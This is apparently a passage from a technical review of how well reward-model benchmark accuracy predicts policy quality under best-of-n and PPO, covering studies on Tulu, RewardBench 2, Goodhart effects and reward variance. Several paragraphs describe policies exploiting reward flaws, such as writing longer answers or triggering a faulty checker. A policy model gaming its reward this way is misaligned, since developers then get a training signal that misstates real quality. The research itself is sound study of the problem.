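This experiment offers little evidence that tests on the policy's own answers predict the outcome best, even though those are the answers PPO scores. For PPO, Llama's answers gave a Spearman coefficient of 0.648, compared with 0.610 for RewardBench's answers, 0.603 for Qwen2-7B's, 0.580 for Mistral-7B's and 0.527 for Vicuna-7B's. Repeated draws of test answers moved the Llama figure by about 0.05, so its lead over RewardBench could be luck. For best-of-n, RewardBench's mixture of answers did better than any single model's. These were Llama's answers before training, though, so the result doesn't settle Razin and colleagues' concern about the answers that appear during training.

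The quality of the two answers in a test pair mattered more than their source. Wen and colleagues sorted several answers to each prompt into bins by gold reward and built test sets from different combinations of bins. Best-of-n performance was most predictable when the better answer was average and the worse one was poor. PPO performance was most predictable when the better answer was good and the worse one was average. It isn't clear why. Best-of-n with 1,280 samples chooses among the very best answers, so one might expect comparisons between good answers to matter more for it than for PPO. The researchers attribute the result to differences between the two algorithms and recommend pairing an average answer with one that is clearly better or worse.

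They also had GPT-4o reword some of the test prompts or replace them with new prompts of the same type. Rewording hardly affected how well accuracy predicted best-of-n results. For PPO, the correlation weakened steadily as the share of reworded prompts grew. A developer whose benchmark prompts only resemble the training prompts should therefore expect accuracy to be less predictive than the headline figure of 0.610 suggests.

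The type of prompt had a stranger effect. The next table gives Spearman coefficients for each RewardBench category. "Own" is the correlation between reward model accuracy in a category and policy quality in the same category, and "best other" is the highest coefficient from a different category.

| Policy quality on | Best-of-n: own | Best-of-n: best other | PPO: own | PPO: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
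| Chat | 0.529 | 0.682 (hard chat) | 0.349 | 0.611 (safety) |
| Hard chat | 0.682 | 0.655 (safety) | 0.484 | 0.576 (safety) |
| Code | 0.717 | 0.646 (safety) | 0.527 | 0.459 (safety) |
| Maths | 0.610 | 0.343 (hard chat) | 0.145 | 0.313 (safety) |
| Safety | 0.687 | 0.705 (hard chat) | 0.533 | 0.521 (hard chat) |

Under PPO, the reward model's accuracy on maths prompts barely predicted how good the policy's maths answers would be, and its accuracy on safety prompts predicted this better. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because PPO changes one set of weights for all prompts, so what the policy learns from chat prompts can alter its maths answers. This explanation fits the contrast with best-of-n, which treats each prompt separately.

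RewardBench's maths pairs are also a poor test of reward models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined them with 14 public reward models. The correct solutions are human-written and average 219 tokens, while the wrong ones come from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF, which tends to write longer solutions. A reward model can therefore pick the right answer by its length. When Kim and colleagues replaced the human solutions with GPT-4o's versions, which averaged 407 tokens, the score of one 1.4-billion-parameter reward model dropped sharply. Still, the same pairs predicted best-of-n reasonably well in Wen and colleagues' experiment, so they can't be the main reason for the 0.145 under PPO.

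### More answers per prompt

Wen and colleagues recommend testing each reward model on more than two answers per prompt. Five answers make ten pairs, and accuracy is the share of those pairs that the model ranks correctly.

| Test | Best-of-n: Spearman | PPO: Spearman | PPO: mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers, accuracy | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 | 0.567 ± 0.082 |
| Five answers, accuracy | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 | 0.554 ± 0.025 |
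| Five answers, ξ coefficient | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 | 0.583 ± 0.047 |
| Five answers, calibration error | 0.173 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.014 | 0.382 ± 0.022 |

The ranges show how much the figures varied when the researchers drew new test answers. The ξ coefficient is a newer measure of agreement between rankings. Calibration error compares the preference probabilities implied by the score gaps with how often the reward model is right. It was nearly useless for predicting policy quality.

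Going from two answers to five raised PPO's Spearman coefficient by only 0.03 and did not improve the chance of finding the best reward model. It more reliably reduced how much the result depends on which answers happen to be in the test, since the ranges shrank by more than half.

Extra answers cost money to label, so Wen and colleagues also compared tests of equal size. With the total number of answers fixed, more answers per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test grew. They then fixed the number of comparisons annotators would make and simulated annotator mistakes with the Bradley-Terry formula. More answers per prompt still helped for best-of-n, but the PPO results did not follow the same trend. Their conference slides recommend more answers per prompt on a fixed budget but do not mention the PPO exception.

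Kim and colleagues found much larger gains by changing where the answers came from. They measured overoptimisation under best-of-n as the area between the proxy and gold reward curves, divided by the area under the gold curve. With a 7-billion-parameter maths policy, accuracy on RewardBench's pairs explained 3% of the variation in this measure across reward models. Accuracy explained 82% when GPT-4o's version of the human solution was paired with one wrong answer from a randomly chosen model, and 94% when the test used three right and three wrong answers from varied models. Rewriting a single model's answers in different styles helped far less. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing easy clues, such as length, and only a little from adding answers.

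How accuracy was measured also mattered. Kim and colleagues' strict version gives credit only if a right answer outscores every wrong one. It suited best-of-n, where a single overrated answer can win, but it correlated less with PPO results. They attribute this to PPO depending more on a stable learning signal than on a perfect ranking.

### What accuracy would predict if errors were pure noise

Wen and colleagues also worked out what the relationship should look like in the simplest possible case, known as regressional Goodhart. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.) In this case the proxy score r is the gold score r* plus independent noise z:

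r = r* + z

Both r* and z follow normal distributions with mean 0, and their standard deviations are σ_r and σ. An answer can earn a high proxy score by being good or by having lucky noise. Gao and colleagues showed that the expected gold score is then a fixed fraction of the proxy score:

expected r* = d × r, with d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

If the noise varies as much as the gold scores do, d is 0.5, and an answer with a proxy score of 3 has an expected gold score of 1.5. (The paper calls d the "degree of overoptimization", although here too a higher value is better.)

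To get the accuracy, take two random answers to a prompt. Their gold scores differ by an amount with variance 2σ_r², and their noise terms differ by an amount with variance 2σ². The proxy puts the pair in the wrong order when the noise difference points the other way from the gold difference and is larger. Wen and colleagues write this probability as an integral and solve it numerically, but it has an exact solution:

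accuracy = 1 − arctan(σ/σ_r) / π

This follows from dividing each difference by its standard deviation and plotting the two results as a point on a plane. All directions from the centre are equally likely, and the wrongly ordered pairs fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(σ/σ_r). Combining the two formulas gives d = cos²(π × accuracy).

Under the same assumptions, the normalised drop ratio for best-of-n is √d, so selecting by the proxy raises the gold score √d times as much as selecting by gold reward would.

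| Accuracy | d | Expected ratio for best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A developer needs to know more than a reward model's accuracy to predict how good the resulting policy will be. Two reward models with equal accuracy can produce policies of different quality, and gold reward can fall as proxy reward rises.

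The best-of-n results fit neither rule. Several reward models were far from the predicted curve. Gold reward hardly declined with further optimisation when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but when the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped, gold reward fell noticeably for almost every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy. Part of the mismatch with the curve may be an artefact, because the researchers normalised the scores before estimating d, though this would not explain the fall in gold reward. If normalising gave both sets of scores a standard deviation of 1, the researchers should have expected √d instead of d, or 0.71 instead of 0.5 at 75% accuracy.

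Some assumption about the noise must therefore be wrong. The noise might have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward without being any better than the model it started from, even with a KL penalty. But the reward models they measured looked light-tailed. Gao and colleagues think their own curves probably fell because the error depends on the answer. For example, a reward model's preference for long answers may be right on ordinary test pairs but wrong once the policy writes answers longer than any in the test.

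### Random flips and real mistakes

Randomly flipping some labels does limited damage to a reward model. Suppose 90% of judges prefer answer A to answer B. After a quarter of the labels are flipped, A still wins 70% of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), though the score gap that best fits the labels shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85. As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, a reward model with enough data would still learn the right order. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a quarter of the training labels with random ones and still measured 80.4% on RewardBench, and 75.7% with half of them replaced.

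Real reward models also make systematic mistakes, such as overrating long or confident answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when annotators' condition shifts their judgments in a consistent direction, the reward model will probably learn that shift. Adding more labels with the same bias would not remove the shift.

Reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, which mark answers right or wrong without a learned preference model, provides clearer evidence on this. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) points out that earlier studies of checker errors mostly flipped rewards at random, and tests systematic errors instead. In one of its arithmetic experiments, the checker wrongly accepted answers with a "python" trigger, and the share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a faultless checker. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*,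 reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger may stall or ruin it even if they are rare at first. This distinction probably applies to preference models too, though the numbers don't. Accuracy counts a harmless random mistake and an exploitable one equally, so it is likely to predict policy quality better among Wen and colleagues' ten reward models than among public ones that each have different biases.

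Wen and colleagues also varied the reward models in other ways, but only with best-of-n. They trained one set from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and another on increasingly large portions of the data. Accuracy predicted policy quality much less well in the second set, possibly because those reward models were so similar. They also used public reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and had GPT-4o judge the results. Reward models with higher RewardBench accuracy generally picked better answers, but those with similar accuracy could give noticeably different results.

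The 90 combinations also contain less information than 90 independent observations would, because they come from only ten reward models and ten PPO runs. Each reward model appears in 18 combinations, nine times as gold and nine times as proxy, so one unlucky run can distort all 18. If the 90 were independent, a Spearman coefficient of 0.61 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.73. With only ten independent observations, the interval would be about −0.03 to 0.90. The real uncertainty is between the two, and the ranges in the paper don't include it because they come from redrawing the test answers, not from retraining the models.

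## Seventeen reward models used to train one 8B policy

Wen and colleagues' ten reward models had the same base model and differed only in their share of flipped labels. Developers usually have to choose among reward models that also differ in size, training data and base model. The Allen Institute for AI has used PPO with more varied reward models to train Tulu, its family of openly published language models.

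### Four reward models and a 13B policy

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tulu 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter policy that the institute had fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 2. They built reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters from the Tulu 2 models of those sizes, and trained each size separately on two datasets. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4, and the second dataset is a mix of about 260,000 pairs from six collections, including UltraFeedback.

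They scored the four reward models on RewardBench, then used each one for best-of-16 sampling and PPO training. The last two columns give the average gain in points over the SFT model, across eight benchmarks for best-of-16 and eleven for PPO.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | Gain from PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0% | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8% | 7.3 | 4.8 |
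| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6% | 10.3 | 6.0 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9% | 9.5 | 5.0 |

The best reward model on RewardBench scored almost 19 points higher than the worst, but the policy trained with it scored 0.6 points lower than the policy trained with the worst. Results differed between reward models by up to 4.5 points with best-of-16, but by only 1.2 points with PPO.

Most of the improvement that carried over to the policy was in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the SFT model scored 46%. PPO raised this to 53% with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model and to 58% with the 70B one. On other tasks, using the 70B reward model instead of the 13B made little difference. Instruction following rose by 1.4 points and truthfulness by 0.8, safety hardly changed, and coding and factual knowledge fell slightly.

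Best-of-16 scores did not predict which tasks would benefit. The 70B reward model trained on the mix picked the best GSM8K answers of the four (67.5% correct), but its PPO policy scored only 51.5%. On AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 judge compares chat answers, the same reward model picked the worst answers of the four (19.0%) but produced the best policy (31.6%, against about 26% for the others). Co-author Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that the larger reward model had helped on some benchmarks but not others, "and not reliably".

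The comparison depends on the KL coefficient and on when training stopped. Ivison and colleagues used a lower KL coefficient for the 70B reward models (0.0325) than for the 13B ones (0.05), because lowering it did not help with the 13B models. They also stopped after one pass through the prompts. When they continued for three passes with the best reward model, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, GSM8K peaked after one pass, and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, peaked after about half a pass. A different stopping point could have changed the averages by as much as the choice of reward model did.

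### One right answer among four

By 2025 the best reward models scored above 90% on RewardBench, which left little room to tell them apart. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. They took about 70% of the prompts from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots to avoid overlap with the benchmarks that developers use to score policies.

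| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, often small ones deep in the answer |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Failure to meet a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Maths | 183 | Wrong solutions |
| Safety | 450 | Answers that comply with a request they should refuse, or the reverse |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to a slightly different question |
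| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to a question with several right ones |

In every domain except ties, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the right one highest. Guessing would give 25%. A reward model that scores the right answer above any given wrong one 80% of the time would get about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) if the three comparisons were independent. They aren't, so its real score would probably be higher, but percentages on this test are not comparable with those on RewardBench.

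Ties need separate scoring because "red" and "green" are equally good answers to a request for a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether every right answer beats every wrong one, and the rest on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0. The model passes both parts because the gap of 1.6 between "green" and "brown" exceeds the spread of 0.4 between "red" and "green". With scores of 5.0, 2.0 and 1.5, the order is still correct, but the model fails the second part because the gap is only 0.5 and the spread is 3.0. A policy trained with PPO would then gain far more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than by switching from "brown" to "green".

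The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 Ties prompts together count as much as the 495 Focus prompts.

### Best-of-16 and PPO give different answers

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with best-of-16 results for 113 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each reward model picked one answer per prompt. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average benchmark score of the answers it picked was 0.87. The researchers had also tried generating the answers with stronger models, but so many of those answers were correct that the choice among them revealed little about the reward models. The correlation is therefore likely to be weaker when the policy is already good at the task.

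The PPO experiments used 17 reward models, each with 8 billion parameters, and started every policy from the same Tulu 3 8B SFT model. The prompts came from Tulu's preference data, the KL coefficient was 0.05 and the learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁷. Each policy's score was its average on nine benchmarks. The SFT model scored 54.1, and a version of it trained with DPO on the same preference data as most of the reward models scored 60.3.

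The next table groups the 17 runs. "Tulu data" means about 270,000 preference pairs labeled by GPT-4o, and "Skywork data" means 80,000 preference pairs selected from existing datasets. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different benchmarks, so a score in one can't be compared with a score in the other.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu, trained on Tulu data or both datasets | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
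| 3 built on Tulu, weak by design | 42.0; 21.9; 6.1 | 49.8; 39.7; 20.8 | 56.4; 54.2; 38.0 |
| 2 built on Tulu, trained on Skywork data only | 65.6; 66.7 | 49.2; 50.0 | 58.5; 57.0 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4; 71.9; 72.9 | 54.7; 55.7; 56.4 | 56.4; 55.8; 54.5 |

The three weak reward models were trained on deliberately flipped preferences. The one that scored 6.1, far below chance, made the policy much worse. The one that scored near chance left it about as good as before, and the one that scored 42.0 improved it a little over a third as much as the good reward models did.

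Among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark scores are not a useful predictor of policy quality after PPO. The reward models' scores span 19 points, but the scores of the policies trained with them span only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6, and the Pearson correlation within the group is −0.26. Much of the remaining variation in policy scores is probably noise, since two reward models trained with identical settings led to policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3.

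Across all 17 reward models, Spearman's coefficient between RewardBench 2 score and result is 0.79 for best-of-16 and −0.04 for PPO. Pearson's coefficient for PPO is 0.72, but it drops to 0.21 without the one run that went very badly. Other benchmarks would not have been much more useful for predicting PPO results, since the three Llama-based reward models also scored high on RewardBench and on the correctness part of PPE.

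The plateau at about 60 may come from the preference data, the prompts or the nine benchmarks, since DPO reached the same level without a separate reward model. The reporting method may also hide differences between reward models. Malik and colleagues tried various training settings and reported the score of the best intermediate checkpoint, so a reward model whose policy peaked briefly and then declined would look as good as one whose policy stayed at its peak. That difference would matter to a developer who can't score every checkpoint on nine benchmarks. Choosing the best checkpoint also favours lucky scores, so PPO's best score of 60.7 isn't a meaningful lead over DPO's 60.3.

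### A reward model from another lineage

The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in the last row of the table, gave the most surprising result. They had the highest RewardBench 2 scores and picked the best answers in best-of-16, but PPO training with them produced policies little better than the one trained with the reward model near chance.

Three of the 17 runs allow a fairly clean comparison because their reward models used the same training data, learning rate and number of passes. The reward model built on Tulu scored 67.9 on the benchmark, and its policy reached 60.4. The two built on Llama Instruct scored 71.9 and 72.9, and their policies reached 55.8 and 54.5. The Tulu run's policy was about 5 points ahead of the Llama runs' policies, which differed from each other by 1.3. With Tulu data alone, the gap between Llama and Tulu was 3 to 4 points.

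Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both trained from Llama 3.1 8B, so the mismatch arose from the post-training done by the institute and Meta, not from differences in architecture or pretraining text. But the match didn't have to be exact. Two of the nine good reward models started from the final Tulu 3 model, after DPO and reinforcement learning, and they worked as well as those built on the SFT model.

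Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO had a smaller effect. With other settings the same, the reward model trained only on Skywork data produced a policy that scored 58.5, while those trained on Tulu data produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3. This 1 to 2 point gap is hardly larger than the difference between repeated runs, so this part of the finding is weaker.

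Unfamiliar prompts can do more damage than this. Ivison and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy based on Llama 3 with a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback. With UltraFeedback prompts, the policy's average score rose from 61.3 to 65.8. When they mixed in extra maths and coding prompts, the average fell to 58.9 and the reasoning score dropped from 60.8 to 40.6. The same change lowered their 13-billion-parameter policy's score by only 0.4 points, so one bad run may exaggerate the risk. But in *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made GRPO training unstable or caused it to collapse, so they took their prompts from that data.

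### Possible causes of the lineage effect

Some explanations for the gap fit the figures poorly. The Llama-based reward models can't have been bad at judging Tulu's initial answers, because they chose among those answers better than any of the others. Unfamiliar prompts don't explain the gap either, since all three had trained on Tulu data. Late overoptimisation is also unlikely, because a policy that improved and then declined would have had a good earlier checkpoint, and none of the checkpoints the researchers scored was far above the starting point.

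The value model may explain the lineage penalty. In Ivison and colleagues' PPO program, it starts as a copy of the reward model, so changing the reward model also changes the value model. A value model from another lineage may estimate future reward poorly from partial Tulu answers, which would make the advantages noisy even if the final scores were good. Best-of-16 has no value model, which would explain why it shows no lineage penalty. Malik and colleagues followed the earlier project's settings, but they don't say how they initialized the value model.

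The scale of the scores could also have caused the lag. If the Llama-based reward models gave narrower score gaps, the same KL penalty would have held their policies closer to the SFT model. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with the coefficient lowered from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the policies still lagged. The lower coefficient corrects for score gaps up to about a third narrower, but not for gaps half as wide. Measuring each reward model's reward variance on the policy's own answers would show whether score scale matters.

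Another possibility is that the reward models pulled the policy towards a different style of writing. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and those built on Tulu or Qwen did the same for their own families. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained when they compared reward models with the same training data. In best-of-16, this bias could only affect the choice among answers Tulu had already written. PPO can change how the policy writes, so even a slight bias could add up over thousands of updates and move the policy in a direction that doesn't help on maths or knowledge questions.

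The 17 runs can't distinguish between these last three explanations. Starting every value model from the SFT model, or repeating the runs with RLOO, which has no value model, would test the value-model explanation. Normalising the scores would test the explanation based on score scale. If the gap remained after both changes, the pull towards Llama's style would be the leading explanation.

Two other projects show that a mismatch doesn't always do harm. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models partly on answers from DeepSeek's models, then trained them as policies with a reward model built on Qwen2.5. The policies' scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, rose by 18 to 20 points. The training used GRPO, which has no value model to inherit a mismatch and which rescales the reward model's scores. This fits two of the three explanations, but the two Qwen generations may also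 be more alike than Tulu and Llama Instruct.

The other project, *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), did use PPO. A 7-billion-parameter reward model from the InternLM family improved a Llama 3.1 policy by 9.0% on average over 20 benchmarks. The resulting policy was 6.7% better than the one trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. But the smaller reward model compares each answer with a reference answer, which ordinary reward models don't use, so its success may not carry over to them.

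Malik and colleagues tested only one kind of mismatch between policy and reward model. All 17 reward models shared the policy's tokenizer, because scoring a policy's tokens with a reward model that splits text differently is awkward to program. None came from a different model family than the policy, although developers who download a reward model often end up pairing it with a policy from another family. The researchers advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own model, rather than use the published reward model directly.

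### Larger reward models

The first Tulu experiment suggested that a much larger reward model improves a policy only a little. Ouyang and colleagues had already used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Their results show that one reward model can be used to train policies both smaller and much larger than itself, but not whether a larger reward model would have worked better.

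In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) made that comparison by training a GLM4-9B policy with reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data. The table gives average scores across five benchmarks, on which the SFT model averaged 50.7.

| Method and answers sampled per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO, 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
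| PPO, 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO, 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model did better every time, by 0.6 to 1.6 points. Sampling 16 answers per prompt with the smaller one gave much of the same advantage. The gains from PPO were again much smaller than those from best-of-n. But on AlignBench, a Chinese test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one had fitted noise in the human preferences, but they did not test this.

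A larger reward model may help more when a small one is easy to exploit. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters that scored within a narrow range on RewardBench, from 92.0% to 95.2%. With the smallest, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers, and much of its apparent progress on Arena-Hard disappeared after a correction for style. The largest gave the best corrected score and about 3 points more on a mathematics competition, but made almost no difference in coding. Their standard recipe had no KL penalty, which left the policy free to exploit a weak reward model. They found that smaller reward models needed this penalty to keep training stable.

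The clearest gains from reward model size come from a different kind of reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used language models as judges that read two stories and write which is better. Because these judges pick a winner instead of giving a score, the researchers trained the policies with online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to fresh pairs of the policy's own answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and measured its quality with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Replacing the 4-billion-parameter judge with the 14-billion-parameter one raised the policy's rating by 163 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 72% of direct comparisons.

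That figure applies to judges that give only a verdict. Among judges that reason before deciding, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. The reasoning judges were also more accurate on the validation pairs at every size, yet the policies trained with them had the lower peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold judge also gave only verdicts, so it may have shared the preferences of the verdict-only judges. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and split 42 to 38.

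### What this suggests for a policy of 1 billion parameters or less

The Tulu and GLM policies had at least 8 billion parameters. Ouyang et al. and Gao et al. used PPO to train policies with 1.3 billion and 1.2 billion parameters, respectively, but neither tested the effect of lineage or benchmark scores. Raychev et al. trained policies with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, but they used online DPO and only 4-billion-parameter judges. Applying the findings to very small policies is therefore extrapolation.

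The most transferable advice is probably to match the reward model to the policy before trying to raise its benchmark score. A developer with a 1-billion-parameter policy could take a larger model from the same family, fine-tune it on the same example answers, and train it as a reward model on preference pairs whose prompts resemble those used in PPO. Ivison and colleagues did much the same when they used a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model to train a 13-billion-parameter one, and saw no lineage penalty. Building the reward model from the policy's own SFT model would be a closer match, but a reward model that small may fall below the level at which the plateau begins.

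The reward model score at which a policy stops improving may be different for a small policy. The 8-billion-parameter policy stopped benefiting from better reward models somewhere between scores of 42 and 50 on RewardBench 2, and the lower end of that range is based on only one run. A small policy might plateau at a lower score because it can't learn the finer distinctions that a good reward model makes. It might also have more to gain than a large one. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, Hou and colleagues found that the average improvement on reasoning tasks shrank from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one, and Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern between 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. These trends may not continue below 1 billion.

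PPO on a policy this small takes little compute compared with the runs described here. A developer with three or four plausible reward models can train a policy with each, ideally more than once, and have people or an independent judge compare the answers. The 17 Tulu runs suggest this would be more informative than the reward models' benchmark scores, once the obviously poor models have been excluded. Later experiments on policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters test how far RewardBench 2 accuracy can narrow the choice before any PPO training.

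## Reward variance and why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Some of the results so far lack a settled explanation. Malik and colleagues got some of their weakest policies from their highest-scoring reward models, and most of Haque and colleagues' news runs failed to raise even the score they were training on. One possible cause is that the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues studied this case mathematically and then in experiments with policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained these policies with RLOO and repeated part of the work with GRPO, but did not use PPO.

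### What reward variance measures

Reward variance belongs to one reward model, one policy and one prompt together. If the policy answered the prompt many times, the scores would have a mean, and the variance is their average squared distance from it:

variance = Σ π(answer) × (r(answer) − mean)²

The sum runs over all possible answers, and π(answer) is the policy's probability of writing each one. The result equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled answers. An answer the policy almost never writes adds little to the sum unless its score is extreme.

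Suppose a policy can give only three answers, A, B and C, in rising order of true quality. A "narrow" reward model gives them nearly equal scores, while a "wide" one gives them scores that are further apart.

| | A | B | C | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | |
| Narrow scores | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.505 | 0.000045 |
| Wide scores | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2025 |

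The narrow reward model ranks all three pairs correctly. Its scores lie 0.005, 0.005 and 0.015 from the mean, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.000025 + 0.3 × 0.000025 + 0.1 × 0.000225 = 0.000045. The wide model wrongly ranks B above C, so its accuracy is two in three, but its variance is 4,500 times as large.

Reward variance is easy to measure because it requires no preference labels. Razin and colleagues sampled 10 answers to each of 500 prompts and scored them.

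### Why low variance slows training

A policy-gradient method raises or lowers an answer's probability according to how far its score is above or below the mean. With the narrow scores, no answer is more than 0.015 from the mean, so the gradient is tiny. Even a policy that always wrote C would raise the average score by only 0.015.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, had already proved a limit on the gradient for a single prompt:

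size of gradient ≤ 6 × L × J × (standard deviation of the scores)^(2/3)

L is the maximum answer length in tokens, and J measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. The limit applies even when the policy's answers are far from the best possible. It also applies to PPO, because PPO's gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient at the first update on each batch. The two stay close while the policy remains near the one that sampled the answers. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because its gradient doesn't have to vanish while the example answers are still unlikely.

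A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly. The 2025 paper rules this out by showing that low variance keeps the higher derivatives small too. It follows that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount satisfies

time ≥ C × (reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is an average over the training prompts, measured on the policy before training. This holds for the gold reward as well as the proxy reward, since a policy whose weights have barely moved can't have improved by any measure. In the example, the cube root of 4,500 is about 16.5, so the minimum time is roughly 16 times as long with the narrow reward model, if C is the same for both.

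This is a lower bound, so actual training times could differ by much more or much less. C is also extremely small, about 5 × 10⁻⁹ / J² for a gain of 0.1 with answers of up to 512 tokens. A developer therefore can't use the theorem to predict how many steps a run will need. It shows only that training must slow down without limit as the variance approaches zero.

The proof covers any language model that uses softmax, the standard way to turn a network's outputs into probabilities, to pick tokens. It assumes scores between −1 and 1, infinitely small training steps, and exact gradients averaged over every possible answer. Real training estimates the gradient from a few samples, which adds noise. In theory, J could grow during training and make up for low variance, though Razin and colleagues saw no sign of this in their experiments.

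### Accurate and slow, inaccurate and fast

To compare reward models, the researchers needed a simpler policy, called a tabular policy, in which each answer has its own adjustable number, so that learning about one answer does not affect what the policy learns about another. They proved that, for any starting tabular policy, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that misranks almost every pair of answers. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a high score and all the others low scores, in the wrong order. Training time still depends on how likely the policy was to write that good answer at the start. If it initially writes the answer once in a thousand attempts, the upper bound they proved on training time is about ten times as long as if it writes it once in a hundred.

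If the three answers above have true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1, the policy starts with an average quality of 0.25. With a tabular policy and no KL penalty, this average initially rises 70 times as fast under the wide reward model. But that policy will eventually give answer B every time, with a quality of 0.5, while the policy trained on the accurate reward model's narrow scores will eventually settle on C, with a quality of 1. The wide reward model therefore produces the better policy only if the run is short enough.

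They also proved that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy. Suppose two answers are equally good, and each reward model gives a high score to only one of them. A policy that often writes the first answer but almost never the second will learn quickly from the reward model that scores the first answer highly, and hardly at all from the other. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes the second answer but almost never the first, so no single ranking of the two reward models is right for both policies.

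These proofs show that such reward models can exist, but not that they are common in practice. The proofs also don't apply to best-of-n, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### What normalising repairs

In the example, normalising each set of scores by dividing it by its own standard deviation (0.0067 and 0.45) makes true quality rise at almost the same initial rate under both reward models, and the accurate one leads to the better final policy. Normalising matters even more with a KL penalty. At a coefficient of 0.05, the best policy for the original narrow scores would have an average quality of only 0.30, because the penalty outweighs the small gaps between scores.

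With many prompts, normalising usually means dividing every score by the same number, so large differences between prompts can shrink the useful differences between answers to the same prompt. If a reward model scores all answers to an easy question near 3 and all answers to a hard question near −3, with gaps of about 0.1 between answers to the same question, the overall standard deviation is about 3, and normalising shrinks those gaps to about 0.03. The policy can't learn from the large difference between the two questions because it has no control over which question it gets.

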